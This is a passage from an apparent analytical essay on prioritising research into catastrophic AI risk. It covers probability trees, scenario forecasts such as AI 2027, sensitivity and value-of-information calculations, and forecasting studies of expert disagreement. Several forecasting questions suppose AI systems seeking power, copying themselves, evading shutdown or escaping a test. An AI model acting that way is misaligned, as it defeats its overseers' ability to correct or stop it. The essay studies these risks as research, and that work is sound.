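Muehlhauser imagined adding hundreds or thousands of branches and using software to show which inputs mattered. He recognised that trees quickly become unmanageable, because every new question multiplies the branches, and said he would prefer influence diagrams if he had more resources. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which began publishing its work in 2021, built something close to this. Its members started from an earlier diagram of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion or explain why two people disagree. They linked these to possible outcomes in software that can take probabilities as inputs. Such a map is useful even before anyone agrees on the numbers, because two people with very different estimates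 of the risk can look for the part of it they disagree about.

### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

People are reluctant to call anything 99% certain. If each of an argument's ten stages warrants 99% confidence, the conclusion warrants about 90%. A cautious forecaster who assigns 90% to each stage will get about 35%. She could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into enough stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

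Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also stated it in reverse, as an argument that things will be fine. He admits that this is a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking in six stages. His better reply is that a forecaster who guesses the total directly can make the opposite mistake and forget how many conditions some outcomes require. Estimating the total both ways and investigating any large gap seems wiser than trusting either method alone.

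The stages also depend on one another. Multiplying the credences is still correct if each one takes the earlier stages as given, as Carlsmith defined his. But people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose AI systems are either hard or easy to control, with equal probability, and a catastrophe needs three failures. Each failure has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The true figure is 26%, because each failure is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. The right credences for the three stages are 50%, 68% and about 76%.

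Dependence between events can also lower the risk. Carlsmith expects early accidents to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, which would make later failures less likely. In ASI-PATH, building a seed AI earlier may lower the risk by making takeoff slower and easier to contain, but it also raises the risk by leaving less time to make the AI's goals safe. An analyst who assessed each factor separately would miss these effects.

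No model includes every pathway. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, and he says the result is a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if there were no strong incentive to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out people using AI to seize power for themselves, a different risk that needs a different response.

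Barrett and Baum fill gaps in their model with catch-all boxes such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", which make it formally complete. An analyst can give these boxes a probability, but nobody can watch for the early signs of an unspecified pathway or design a policy against it. A large catch-all is still useful as a warning, because if an analyst puts 40% of the risk there, her ranking of the listed pathways covers only the other 60%.

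The accuracy of the lower bound also depends on the credences behind it. Carlsmith has general doubts about his own, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it. Both reasons suggest that the figure could be too high, and adding more boxes would not correct that.

### Scenarios and games

The main alternative to a tree is a story. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It centers on a fictional company, OpenBrain, which races a Chinese rival and has to decide whether to slow down. The scenario has two endings, one for each decision.

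A story this detailed is almost certainly false as a whole. If it contains 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that there is value in working through what might happen and offering specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. Writing out the details forces an author to notice steps that don't fit together, and gives critics something to check.

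Writers who always choose the most likely next step can mislead themselves about timing. If three successive steps each take one year with a probability of 60% and four years otherwise, their story would show all three finished in three years. But the probability that all three take one year is only 22%, and the most likely total is six years.

Kokotajlo's record gave *AI 2027* some of its authority. In 2021 he published a scenario for the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions include a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen and US limits on chip exports to China, which he forecast for 2024 but which came in 2022. This is evidence of skill, but a co-author may judge his forecasts generously, and people remember the scenarios that came true better than those that didn't.

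The new scenario, AI 2027, was checked more systematically. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power; averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on a leading test of programming ability was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

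In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the improvement may come from their dropping the older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. Another component, how much AI speeds up AI research, depends heavily on hindsight. One author explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that its very low score came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting speedup.

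Their method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast reality is moving along it, and stretch or compress the rest. This works only if the scenario has the right events in the right order, and the grading turned up several places where it may not. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the actual lead among American companies at zero to two months. By August, China hadn't merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026, and the authors judged that section "more of a miss".

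The missing lead may matter more to a strategist than the 65%. Bostrom wanted the leader to have time to slow down near the end, and a company that is one month ahead probably can't do that without an agreement with its competitors. So readers of a scenario that predicts the pace well could still choose the wrong intervention.

The forecast dates have been unstable. In the February grading, the authors said they had moved their forecasts later during 2025, and Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 was substantial but under 50%.

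Tabletop exercises are better suited to studying choices, because real people make the choices. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed one, Intelligence Rising, to help decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to a page of the same name from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Players act as governments and AI companies. A player may try something that no analyst had put in a tree, and so identify one of the possibilities in the catch-all.

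The published results support only modest conclusions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an elicitation specialist ask the game's three senior facilitators about recurring storylines and player behaviour, and about how their own views had changed. The results therefore depend on three people's memories of the 43 sessions. The designers also built the game around a race between states and companies, so the lesson that races are destabilising is less surprising than it would be if the game had started from a neutral position.

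Results are easier to compare when different players face the same crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American policy research institute. The players acted as a committee of senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response. If all four groups ask for a power or information that the government lacks, that is a decent reason to prepare it. But four runs are far too few to estimate how often officials would choose each response.

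### What a pathway study has to deliver

A pathway study is useful to a decision-maker if it changes how likely she thinks one pathway is compared with another, shows her which early signs to watch for, or identifies a point where someone can intervene.

The relative likelihoods of different routes to catastrophe are more useful to a funder than the total probability. If Carlsmith's 5% estimate doubles because every route has become twice as likely, she has a reason to move money from other causes to AI, but no new reason to prefer one AI project to another. If the total stays at 5% while the risk shifts from a single company with a long lead to many close competitors, she may want to change nearly everything she funds.

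An early sign of one pathway has to be less likely under the rival pathways. Suppose someone has a 20% credence in a scenario like *AI 2027*, and something happens that was 90% likely under that scenario. If it was 60% likely under the alternatives, her credence should rise only to 27%. If it was 10% likely under them, her credence should rise to 69%. Many of *AI 2027*'s correct predictions are the weaker kind of evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that one correct passage, on how companies would train AI to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. A sharp rise in how much AI speeds up AI research would be a better sign, because it isn't expected in slower scenarios. The sign also has to come early enough to act on, and someone has to have decided in advance what to do when it appears.

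To find a point of intervention, a study has to identify an actor, something the actor can do, and the period in which it would still work. "Containment fails" only suggests where to look, but a government can consider a proposal such as "a review board could require containment before a company trains its next system", and an analyst can then ask which companies the board would miss. Barrett and Baum point out that a national board can't review foreign projects without a treaty and may not know about secret ones.

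Decision-makers can sometimes use a study to reject fragile plans even if it doesn't establish which pathway is likelier. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it assumes that the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A funder can check each proposal against both cases without deciding which is likelier.

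## Working out which factors matter most

A pathway study gives a funder a list of factors that the outcome depends on, usually more than she can investigate. If an adviser tells her that one factor matters most, he could mean that it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the risk, that it accounts for most of the disagreement between people who estimate the risk differently, or that learning its value would change what she should do. These can be three different factors. The funder most needs to know the third, but the first two are easier to measure.

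### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means calculating how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. Muehlhauser wanted software to do this for his probability tree. A hypothetical model might calculate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities: that AGI arrives this century, that it then seeks power against its developers' wishes, and that nobody stops it in time.

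| Factor | Range | Risk when only this factor varies | Share of the variance of log risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.2% to 2.2% | 2% |
| Power-seeking | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.2% to 12% | 91% |
| Failure to stop it | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.9% to 2.8% | 7% |

The analyst treats the factors as independent and log-uniform, which means that ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints are equally likely. For example, the power-seeking factor is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2. A log-uniform distribution suits a number she knows only very roughly.

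The third column comes from a one-at-a-time analysis. She sets every factor to its median, which gives a risk of 1.6%, and then varies each factor across its range while holding the others fixed. The method is quick and easy to explain, but it can miss factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If she starts with both working, the failure of either one alone doesn't cause a catastrophe, so both look irrelevant.

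A variance-based analysis lets all the factors vary at once. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For each factor, the analyst works out how much of the result's variance would disappear, on average, if she learned that factor's value. If Y is the result and X is the factor,

share due to X = Var( E[Y | X] ) / Var(Y).

In the example with two safeguards, each accounts for 9% of the variance by itself. The other 82% comes from the interaction between them.

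The shares in the table are easy to work out by hand. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent terms add. The logarithm of a log-uniform factor has a variance of (ln(high/low))²/12, which is 0.03 for arrival, 1.28 for power-seeking and 0.10 for failure to stop it, so power-seeking contributes 91% of the total variance. If she analyses the risk itself instead of its logarithm, the shares become 2%, 80% and 8%, and interactions make up the remaining tenth or so.

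Power-seeking ranks first only because its range is so wide. The risk is the product of the three factors, so raising any one of them by a tenth raises the risk by a tenth. Another analyst who was sure that power-seeking lay between 0.2 and 0.3 would find that it explained about 10% of the variance and that failure to stop it explained 70%. Readers of a sensitivity analysis should therefore ask where the ranges came from, because an overconfident analyst can make an important factor look unimportant by giving it too narrow a range.

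### When the largest uncertainty changes no decision

Suppose the funder can pay for one of two programmes. Programme A would prevent a tenth of the failures to stop a power-seeking AI. Programme B would lower the chance of failure by 4 percentage points, however high it was to begin with. They reduce the risk by

A: arrival × power-seeking × failure × 0.1

B: arrival × power-seeking × 0.04.

Power-seeking multiplies the value of both programmes. If it is 0.5, both do fifty times as much good as at 0.01, but their ranking doesn't change. So the expected value of perfect information about power-seeking is zero for this choice, even though power-seeking explains 91% of the variance.

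The choice depends only on whether the chance of failure is above 0.4. On her current beliefs B is slightly better, with an expected reduction of 0.34 percentage points against 0.31 for A. Learning the exact chance of failure would raise the expected reduction by about 0.03 points, because she could switch to A if it was above 0.4. Only a study of the chance of failure could improve her decision, even though it accounts for 7% of the variance and another factor accounts for 91%.

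Power-seeking becomes relevant again if she can spend the money outside AI. If a pandemic project offered a guaranteed reduction of 0.1 points, she would prefer it to B whenever power-seeking was below about 0.037, and she thinks there is a one in three chance of that. A ranking of factors by their value to a decision therefore holds only for the set of options being compared.

People can also disagree because each is sure of a different value for the same factor. Suppose two advisers accept the whole table, except that one is sure the chance of failure is 0.2 and the other is sure it is 0.6. The second adviser's estimate of the risk is three times the first's. The chance of failure is their crux, because evidence about power-seeking would change both estimates by the same proportion.

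### Conditional Trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find the questions that matter most to forecasts of AI risk. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues started by interviewing 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate. Most described worsening signs at three dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

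A team then turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. For example, one expert worried about AI systems locking people out of important parts of their own lives. In the finished question, this meant that by 2030 AI systems in some country had frozen the assets of 1% of the population for a year, kept 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election, or done one of several similar things.

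Eight forecasters rated the questions. Seven were official superforecasters, and the eighth had a comparable record. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and later about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

The score for a question c depends on how far its answer would move a forecast of the catastrophe U:

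score = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. McCaslin and colleagues divide the score by its highest possible value, which a question would reach only if its answer settled whether the catastrophe would happen. The result is the percentage of her uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

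*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the Institute's other study, gives the example of Alice, who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate for the catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. The question of whether it will happen scores 2.08% of the maximum, high by the study's standards.

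In *Conditional Trees*, these five questions had the highest average scores among the superforecasters:

- By 2050, will AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and will experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat? (6.34%)
- By 2030, will AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their money, votes, travel, internet access, housing or jobs? (3.55%)
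- Will revenue from deep learning double every two years before 2030? (1.68%)
- By 2050, will developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has sought power? (1.59%)
- By 2030, will experts judge that someone could make an extinction-level pathogen fairly cheaply within 70 years? (1.37%)

The best question from the forecasting sites, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to the core problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027, scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. The p-value was .025, so a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the two methods were equally good. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the evidence is weaker (p = .10).

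The ratio of nine somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Most of the interview questions reached the final comparison because they had looked informative in the first round, while the researchers chose the others for their popularity. Users of forecasting sites often pick questions because the events themselves interest them, rather than for what the answers would show about something else. The absolute scores are also low. On average, the interview questions resolving by 2030 removed a little over 1% of the forecasters' uncertainty.

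With eight raters, one rater can also decide the ranking. McCaslin and colleagues say that the question about people losing access to money and votes benefited from one strongly positive rating, and that every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it. They also compared each score with the same rater's scores for other questions, which stops people with generally high scores from dominating. On this measure, the question about a million deaths fell from first place to the middle of the list. The new top question, which had scored only 0.54%, was whether AI investment would be high in 2070 while experts still found safety very hard and politicians paid it too little attention.

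The forecasts were not very stable. The group's average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25% in the main survey and 0.94% in a follow-up about seven months later, mostly because two people had raised theirs about fourfold. Events in the meantime or thinking through the scenarios may explain the change.

Eleven experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 16.8%, also rated some of the questions, but only four to six of them rated each one. They gave their highest score, 14.71%, to the question of whether there would still be no demonstrably aligned AGI in 2070, which the superforecasters scored at 0.37%. Because the experts were all worried about AI and the superforecasters were all sceptical, the study can't show whether expertise or attitude explains the difference in their scores.

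Asking experts what would change their minds seems a good way to find neglected questions. About 40% of the topic labels on the interview questions concerned alignment or harm from AI, compared with 19% of those on questions from the forecasting sites. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mainly monitor capabilities and investment may be watching the wrong signs. Their suggestion would be worth testing with a larger group before any government changes what it monitors.

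### Movement in a forecast is not value to a decision

The Institute calls its score "value of information", but "informativeness" would be a better name, because the formula doesn't include the available options or how good they are. A question can have zero informativeness even if answering it would greatly improve a decision. Suppose a funder thinks careless companies and hostile governments are equally likely to be the source of the danger, and that the chance of catastrophe is 25% in either case. One programme would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points if companies are the problem and by nothing if governments are, and another would do the reverse. Finding out which is the problem would let her choose the right programme, raising the expected reduction from 2 points to 4. But her forecast would stay at 25% whatever she learned, so the question's informativeness is zero.

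By contrast, learning the power-seeking factor in the earlier model would change the forecast a lot without affecting the choice between A and B. McCaslin and colleagues expect more informative questions to be more useful for decisions. That may be true on average, but they didn't ask anyone in their study to make a decision.

The scores also mix causes with symptoms. If the US government passes strict rules on AI, they may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants considered both effects when they imagined an event. A high-scoring question is therefore worth watching, but a government can't use the score to decide whether to encourage the event or prevent it.

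It is hard to work out how warning shots, accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic, affect the risk. On average, the experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems had shut many people out of money or votes. A reader asked why such an event wouldn't alarm governments into reducing the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did may have expected a weaker reaction to this kind of harm than to deaths.

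It also pointed out that worried participants in its other study expected less risk after a series of deadly AI accidents. But much the same people gave opposite answers depending on how long they thought about the question. After about ten minutes, their median estimate of the risk following such accidents was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below their starting estimate of 25%.

### The adversarial collaboration

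An adversarial collaboration is a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, with eleven "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

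Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, either by making humanity extinct or by reducing its population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the response of governments and the public to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said.

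Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a survey at the end each group could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. The researchers also looked for near-term events that might explain the gap. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 and longer forecasts on four.

The researchers used a second measure, the "value of discrimination", to find out whether learning the answer to a question would reduce disagreement between two people. It compares their present disagreement with the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. The table gives median results for a selection of questions. The last column covers all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

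| Question | Informativeness, concerned | Informativeness, sceptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, will evaluators find that AI can replicate by itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | Narrows by 5.35% |
| By 2030, will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0.00% | Widens by 10.33% |
| In 2030, will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% | Narrows by 0.57% |
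| By 2030, will major powers declare war on each other and fight for a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% | Narrows by 2.11% |
| Will US economic growth average 4% or more from 2023 to 2030? | 0.00% | 0.00% | Narrows by 0.09% |
| Will AI bring transformative economic growth by 2070? | 8.93% | 0.02% | Widens by 5.34% |

A factor can evidently account for much of one person's uncertainty without helping to settle a dispute. The question about transformative growth was by far the most informative for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about whether such growth would show that people could control powerful AI or that dangerous AI was close. The question about alignment researchers would probably widen the gap, because the concerned participants trust those researchers and most of the sceptics don't. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people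 who think like its own members would change their minds.

The first question in the table was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. It is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find such abilities by the end of 2030. Learning the answer would be expected to close about 5% of the gap for the median pair, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 22.7. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would widen, because the concerned participant's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% while the sceptic's would barely move from 0.2%. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which evaluators don't find them and the concerned participant's estimate falls.

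Several cruxes together might explain much more than 5%. But the researchers didn't ask how people would react to combinations of answers, and the percentages can't be added because the events are related.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

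Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two groups reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group gave such arguments more weight. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader objected that this difference might not be general, because the concerned group might trust long arguments only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply a theory, whatever kind of evidence they usually prefer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it covered only AI.

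This large gap matters more for some decisions than for others. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 2 percentage points if the concerned group's final estimate is right, but by only 0.012 points if the sceptics' is, so a donor choosing between AI and another cause needs to know which group is right. But one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A government that agreed could act without settling the dispute, at least for risks in that range.

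### Which cruxes have resolved

Most of these questions run until the end of 2030. An alarming event could resolve one early, but it usually takes until the deadline to confirm that an event didn't happen. The reassuring results that should bring the two groups closer therefore can't come for another four years.

No public finding seems to have settled the METR question, and even an alarming accident might not settle it. If AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers, that would be a serious loss of control, but the crux requires evaluators to conclude that AI can replicate by itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild.

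Someone who expects dangerous AI might count such an accident as the kind of event the question was about, while a sceptic might insist on the exact wording. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. A worried forecaster may imagine an AI resisting shutdown by defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Their forecasts then differ partly because they are about different events.

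Other cruxes are easier to check. The major powers have not declared war on one another. A fall in corporate AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured the sceptics, but investment has grown instead.

In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late. The experts were closer, but that is only weak evidence that their forecasts about extinction are also better.

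When the remaining cruxes resolve, someone will still have to ask the forecasters whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose starting this in 2030. There is already reason to expect surprises. The concerned participants predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention.

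## Finding and comparing interventions

A danger can be large and hotly debated while nobody has a good way to reduce it. What a funder needs to know is how much her next million dollars would change. The significance of an intervention, in this sense, is its marginal effect per unit of cost:

significance = (risk without the intervention − risk with it) / extra cost.

The size of a problem is different from how much good additional spending on it would do. Suppose one danger adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and spending another million dollars on it would reduce the risk by 0.001 points. A second danger adds only 1 point, but the same million would reduce the risk by 0.01 points. The million would do ten times as much good if spent on the smaller danger.

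Significance also differs from past success. Suppose a programme removed 1 point of risk with its first $10 million, an average of 0.1 points per million. If it would spend the next million on office improvements that don't reduce risk, the marginal effect of that million is zero.

*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) lists four core questions: what the risks are, how big they are, which actions can reduce them, and by how much. A funder who can answer only the first two can rank the risks but not the actions she could fund.

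### Valuing research without pricing lives

Analysts usually compare the value of research with its cost by expressing both in dollars, which requires putting a dollar value on the lives at stake. Barrett wanted to avoid this because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He instead measures how much each option reduces the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar, and assumes the funder picks the option with the highest ratio.

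Research adds to her bill but may lead her to a better option. It is worth paying for until the extra cost brings her ratio back down to where it started. If w is the most she should pay, then

reduction before / cost before = reduction after / (cost after + w),

where "before" and "after" refer to the best option before and after the research, and all four quantities are expected values. Solving for w gives

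w = cost before × (reduction after / reduction before) − cost after.

For example, her best option might cost $10 million and lower the annual risk by 2 in a million. If she expects research to lead her to an option that costs the same and lowers the risk by 3 in a million, then w = 10 × 1.5 − 10 = $5 million. If she spends $5 million on the research, she lowers the risk by 3 in a million for a total of $15 million, which is the same reduction per dollar as before.

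The harm done by a catastrophe would multiply the reductions on both sides of the first equation, so it cancels out. Baum and Barrett caution that this treats all global catastrophes as equally bad, though some would kill far more people than others. They add that if the harm is infinite, dividing it by itself isn't valid.

A government also can't use the method to decide whether the cheapest available reduction is worth buying, because that requires putting a price on lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million per life that US regulators generally use. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year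 on AI risk, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, at least 1% was justified even if future generations were given no weight. His figure is for the whole budget, which Barrett's ratios can help divide up.

Choosing projects for a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, and funding them in order of benefit per dollar doesn't always produce the best set. A funder with $10 million might find one project that costs $6 million and removes 0.9 points of risk, and two that each cost $5 million and remove 0.6 points. The $6 million project removes the most risk per dollar, but funding it leaves too little money for either of the others, which together would remove 1.2 points.

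### Asteroids, food and nuclear war

Barrett illustrated his method with two ways of reducing risk. One is a system for tracking and deflecting asteroids, costing $250 million a year for 30 years. The other is a year's food for 7 billion people, costing 70 cents per person per day, in case dust or smoke ruins the harvests. Tracking helps only against asteroids that telescopes can see in time. Food would also help people survive a collision with a dark comet, or a nuclear war.

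He gave each input a range, assuming that tracking removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids and that food removes between 10% and 90% of each risk it affects. He put the annual probability of a catastrophic nuclear war between 0 and 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000. The risk from visible asteroids that nobody has found yet is far lower, at around 1 in 2 million a year.

The table gives the average reduction in the annual risk for each $1 billion spent, in chances per billion.

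| | Total cost | Nuclear war left out | Nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid tracking | $7.5 billion | 40 | 40 |
| Food stockpile | $1.8 trillion | 2 | 100 |

Tracking is about twenty times as cost-effective as food if the comparison leaves out nuclear war, but food is about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking if nuclear war is included. An analyst who studied only collisions from space would have recommended the wrong intervention to anyone who also cares about war. A strategist could make the same mistake by comparing ways to reduce the risk from power-seeking AI systems without considering what each would do about people who misuse AI.

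Barrett also calculated the value of perfect information about all the uncertain inputs, which was $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. When he simulated 10,000 possible versions of the world, food was the better buy in 80% of them with nuclear war included, while tracking was better in 99.9% without it.

The $400 million figure therefore seems to depend on about ten simulated worlds in which comets are unusually common and the stockpile works unusually well. Those worlds would have to average about $400 billion each. Another 10,000 simulations could easily give a noticeably different figure.

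The algebra in Barrett's appendix also has a gap. His break-even condition compares averages, but the formula he derives from it takes the average of a ratio, which is usually a different number. He justifies the step by saying the operations are linear, but division isn't. In a rough calculation from his inputs, working out w in each simulated world and then averaging gives a figure close to the published $2 billion.

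The break-even condition itself gives a very different result. With perfect information, the funder would skip the $1.8 trillion stockpile about a fifth of the time, saving $360 billion on average. She would lose about 5% of the expected risk reduction, which is worth about $90 billion at her old rate, so the research is worth roughly $270 billion.

With nuclear war left out, the same condition gives a negative value for information that she is free to ignore, which can't be right. She would buy the stockpile in one world in a thousand, adding $1.8 billion to her average bill for a benefit worth less than $0.7 billion at her old rate. The error arises because picking the best ratio in every world doesn't produce the best ratio overall.

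Barrett presents the model as an illustration, and the reversal in the table doesn't depend on this step. But the dollar figures aren't a sound basis for setting a research budget.

### Can research pay if the choice stays the same?

Under the standard definition of the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), information that can't change a decision has no value. Barrett claims that research can still have positive value when it doesn't change which option is best, as long as it is cheap enough and reduces uncertainty enough.

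His own formula doesn't support this. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and is equally likely to remove 1 or 3 points of risk. Before the research, the expected reduction is 2 points. Afterwards the funder will know whether it is 1 or 3, but the average of those two possible results is still 2. An ideal funder can't expect a study to move her estimate in a particular direction, because if she did, she would already have moved it. The expected reduction and expected cost are the same before and after the research, so w = 10 × (2/2) − 10 = 0.

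For w to be positive with the same option, the research has to raise the expected reduction or lower the expected cost. For example, engineers can do this by inventing a better telescope. That is a good reason to fund engineers, but the gain comes from having a better telescope, not from knowing more about the old one.

A mistake in the calculation can also make research that changed nothing appear valuable. If an analyst drew the "before" and "after" reductions independently from the two possibilities, the ratio between them would be 1, 3, 1/3 or 1, which averages 1.33. The formula would then value the research at $3.3 million.

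Barrett's statement that the best option "is expected" to stay the same has two more charitable readings. It could mean only that a switch is unlikely. Under the standard definition, a small chance of switching does have value. Or it could mean that the funder would keep the same option but buy more or less of it. That would still change her decision, so an analyst should list each amount as a separate option.

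### Discovering an option

All these calculations start from options that someone has already thought of. In the earlier example, the funder had to choose between programme A, the emergency shutdown plan, and programme B, the training of regulators. Suppose a researcher now proposes programme C, which would do fairly well however fast AI progresses.

| | Abrupt (credence 0.4) | Gradual (credence 0.6) | Expected reduction |
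|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Programme B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Programme C | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The best expected reduction rises from 0.52 points to 0.57 only because the funder now has a better option to choose. She is as unsure about AI progress as she was before.

Programme C also makes research on the pace of progress less valuable. With perfect information she would still choose A if progress is abrupt and B if it is gradual, which gives an average of 0.76, so the EVPI falls from 0.24 to 0.19. The value of the study with an 80% chance of being right falls from 0.12 to about 0.09. If it reported gradual progress, she would now stay with C, because B would do too badly if the report were wrong.

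C isn't the best programme in either column. Someone who looks for the best response to each scenario would never pick it, and might not even list it as an option. But it protects her if she is wrong about which scenario she is in.

Other discoveries make forecasting more valuable. Suppose the researcher had instead proposed programme D, worth 1.5 points if progress is abrupt and nothing if it is gradual. The best expected reduction would rise to 0.6, and the EVPI would rise from 0.24 to 0.36, because a funder who knew how progress would go could choose D only when it would work. A funder planning a forecasting study should therefore first spend a little time looking for more options, since they could make the study more or less worthwhile.

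The literature review *Advanced AI governance* similarly divides research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options by mapping who could influence AI and how, and work that recommends priorities. The same team can do all three, but a well-researched ranking is of little use if it omits the best option.

### Asking experts

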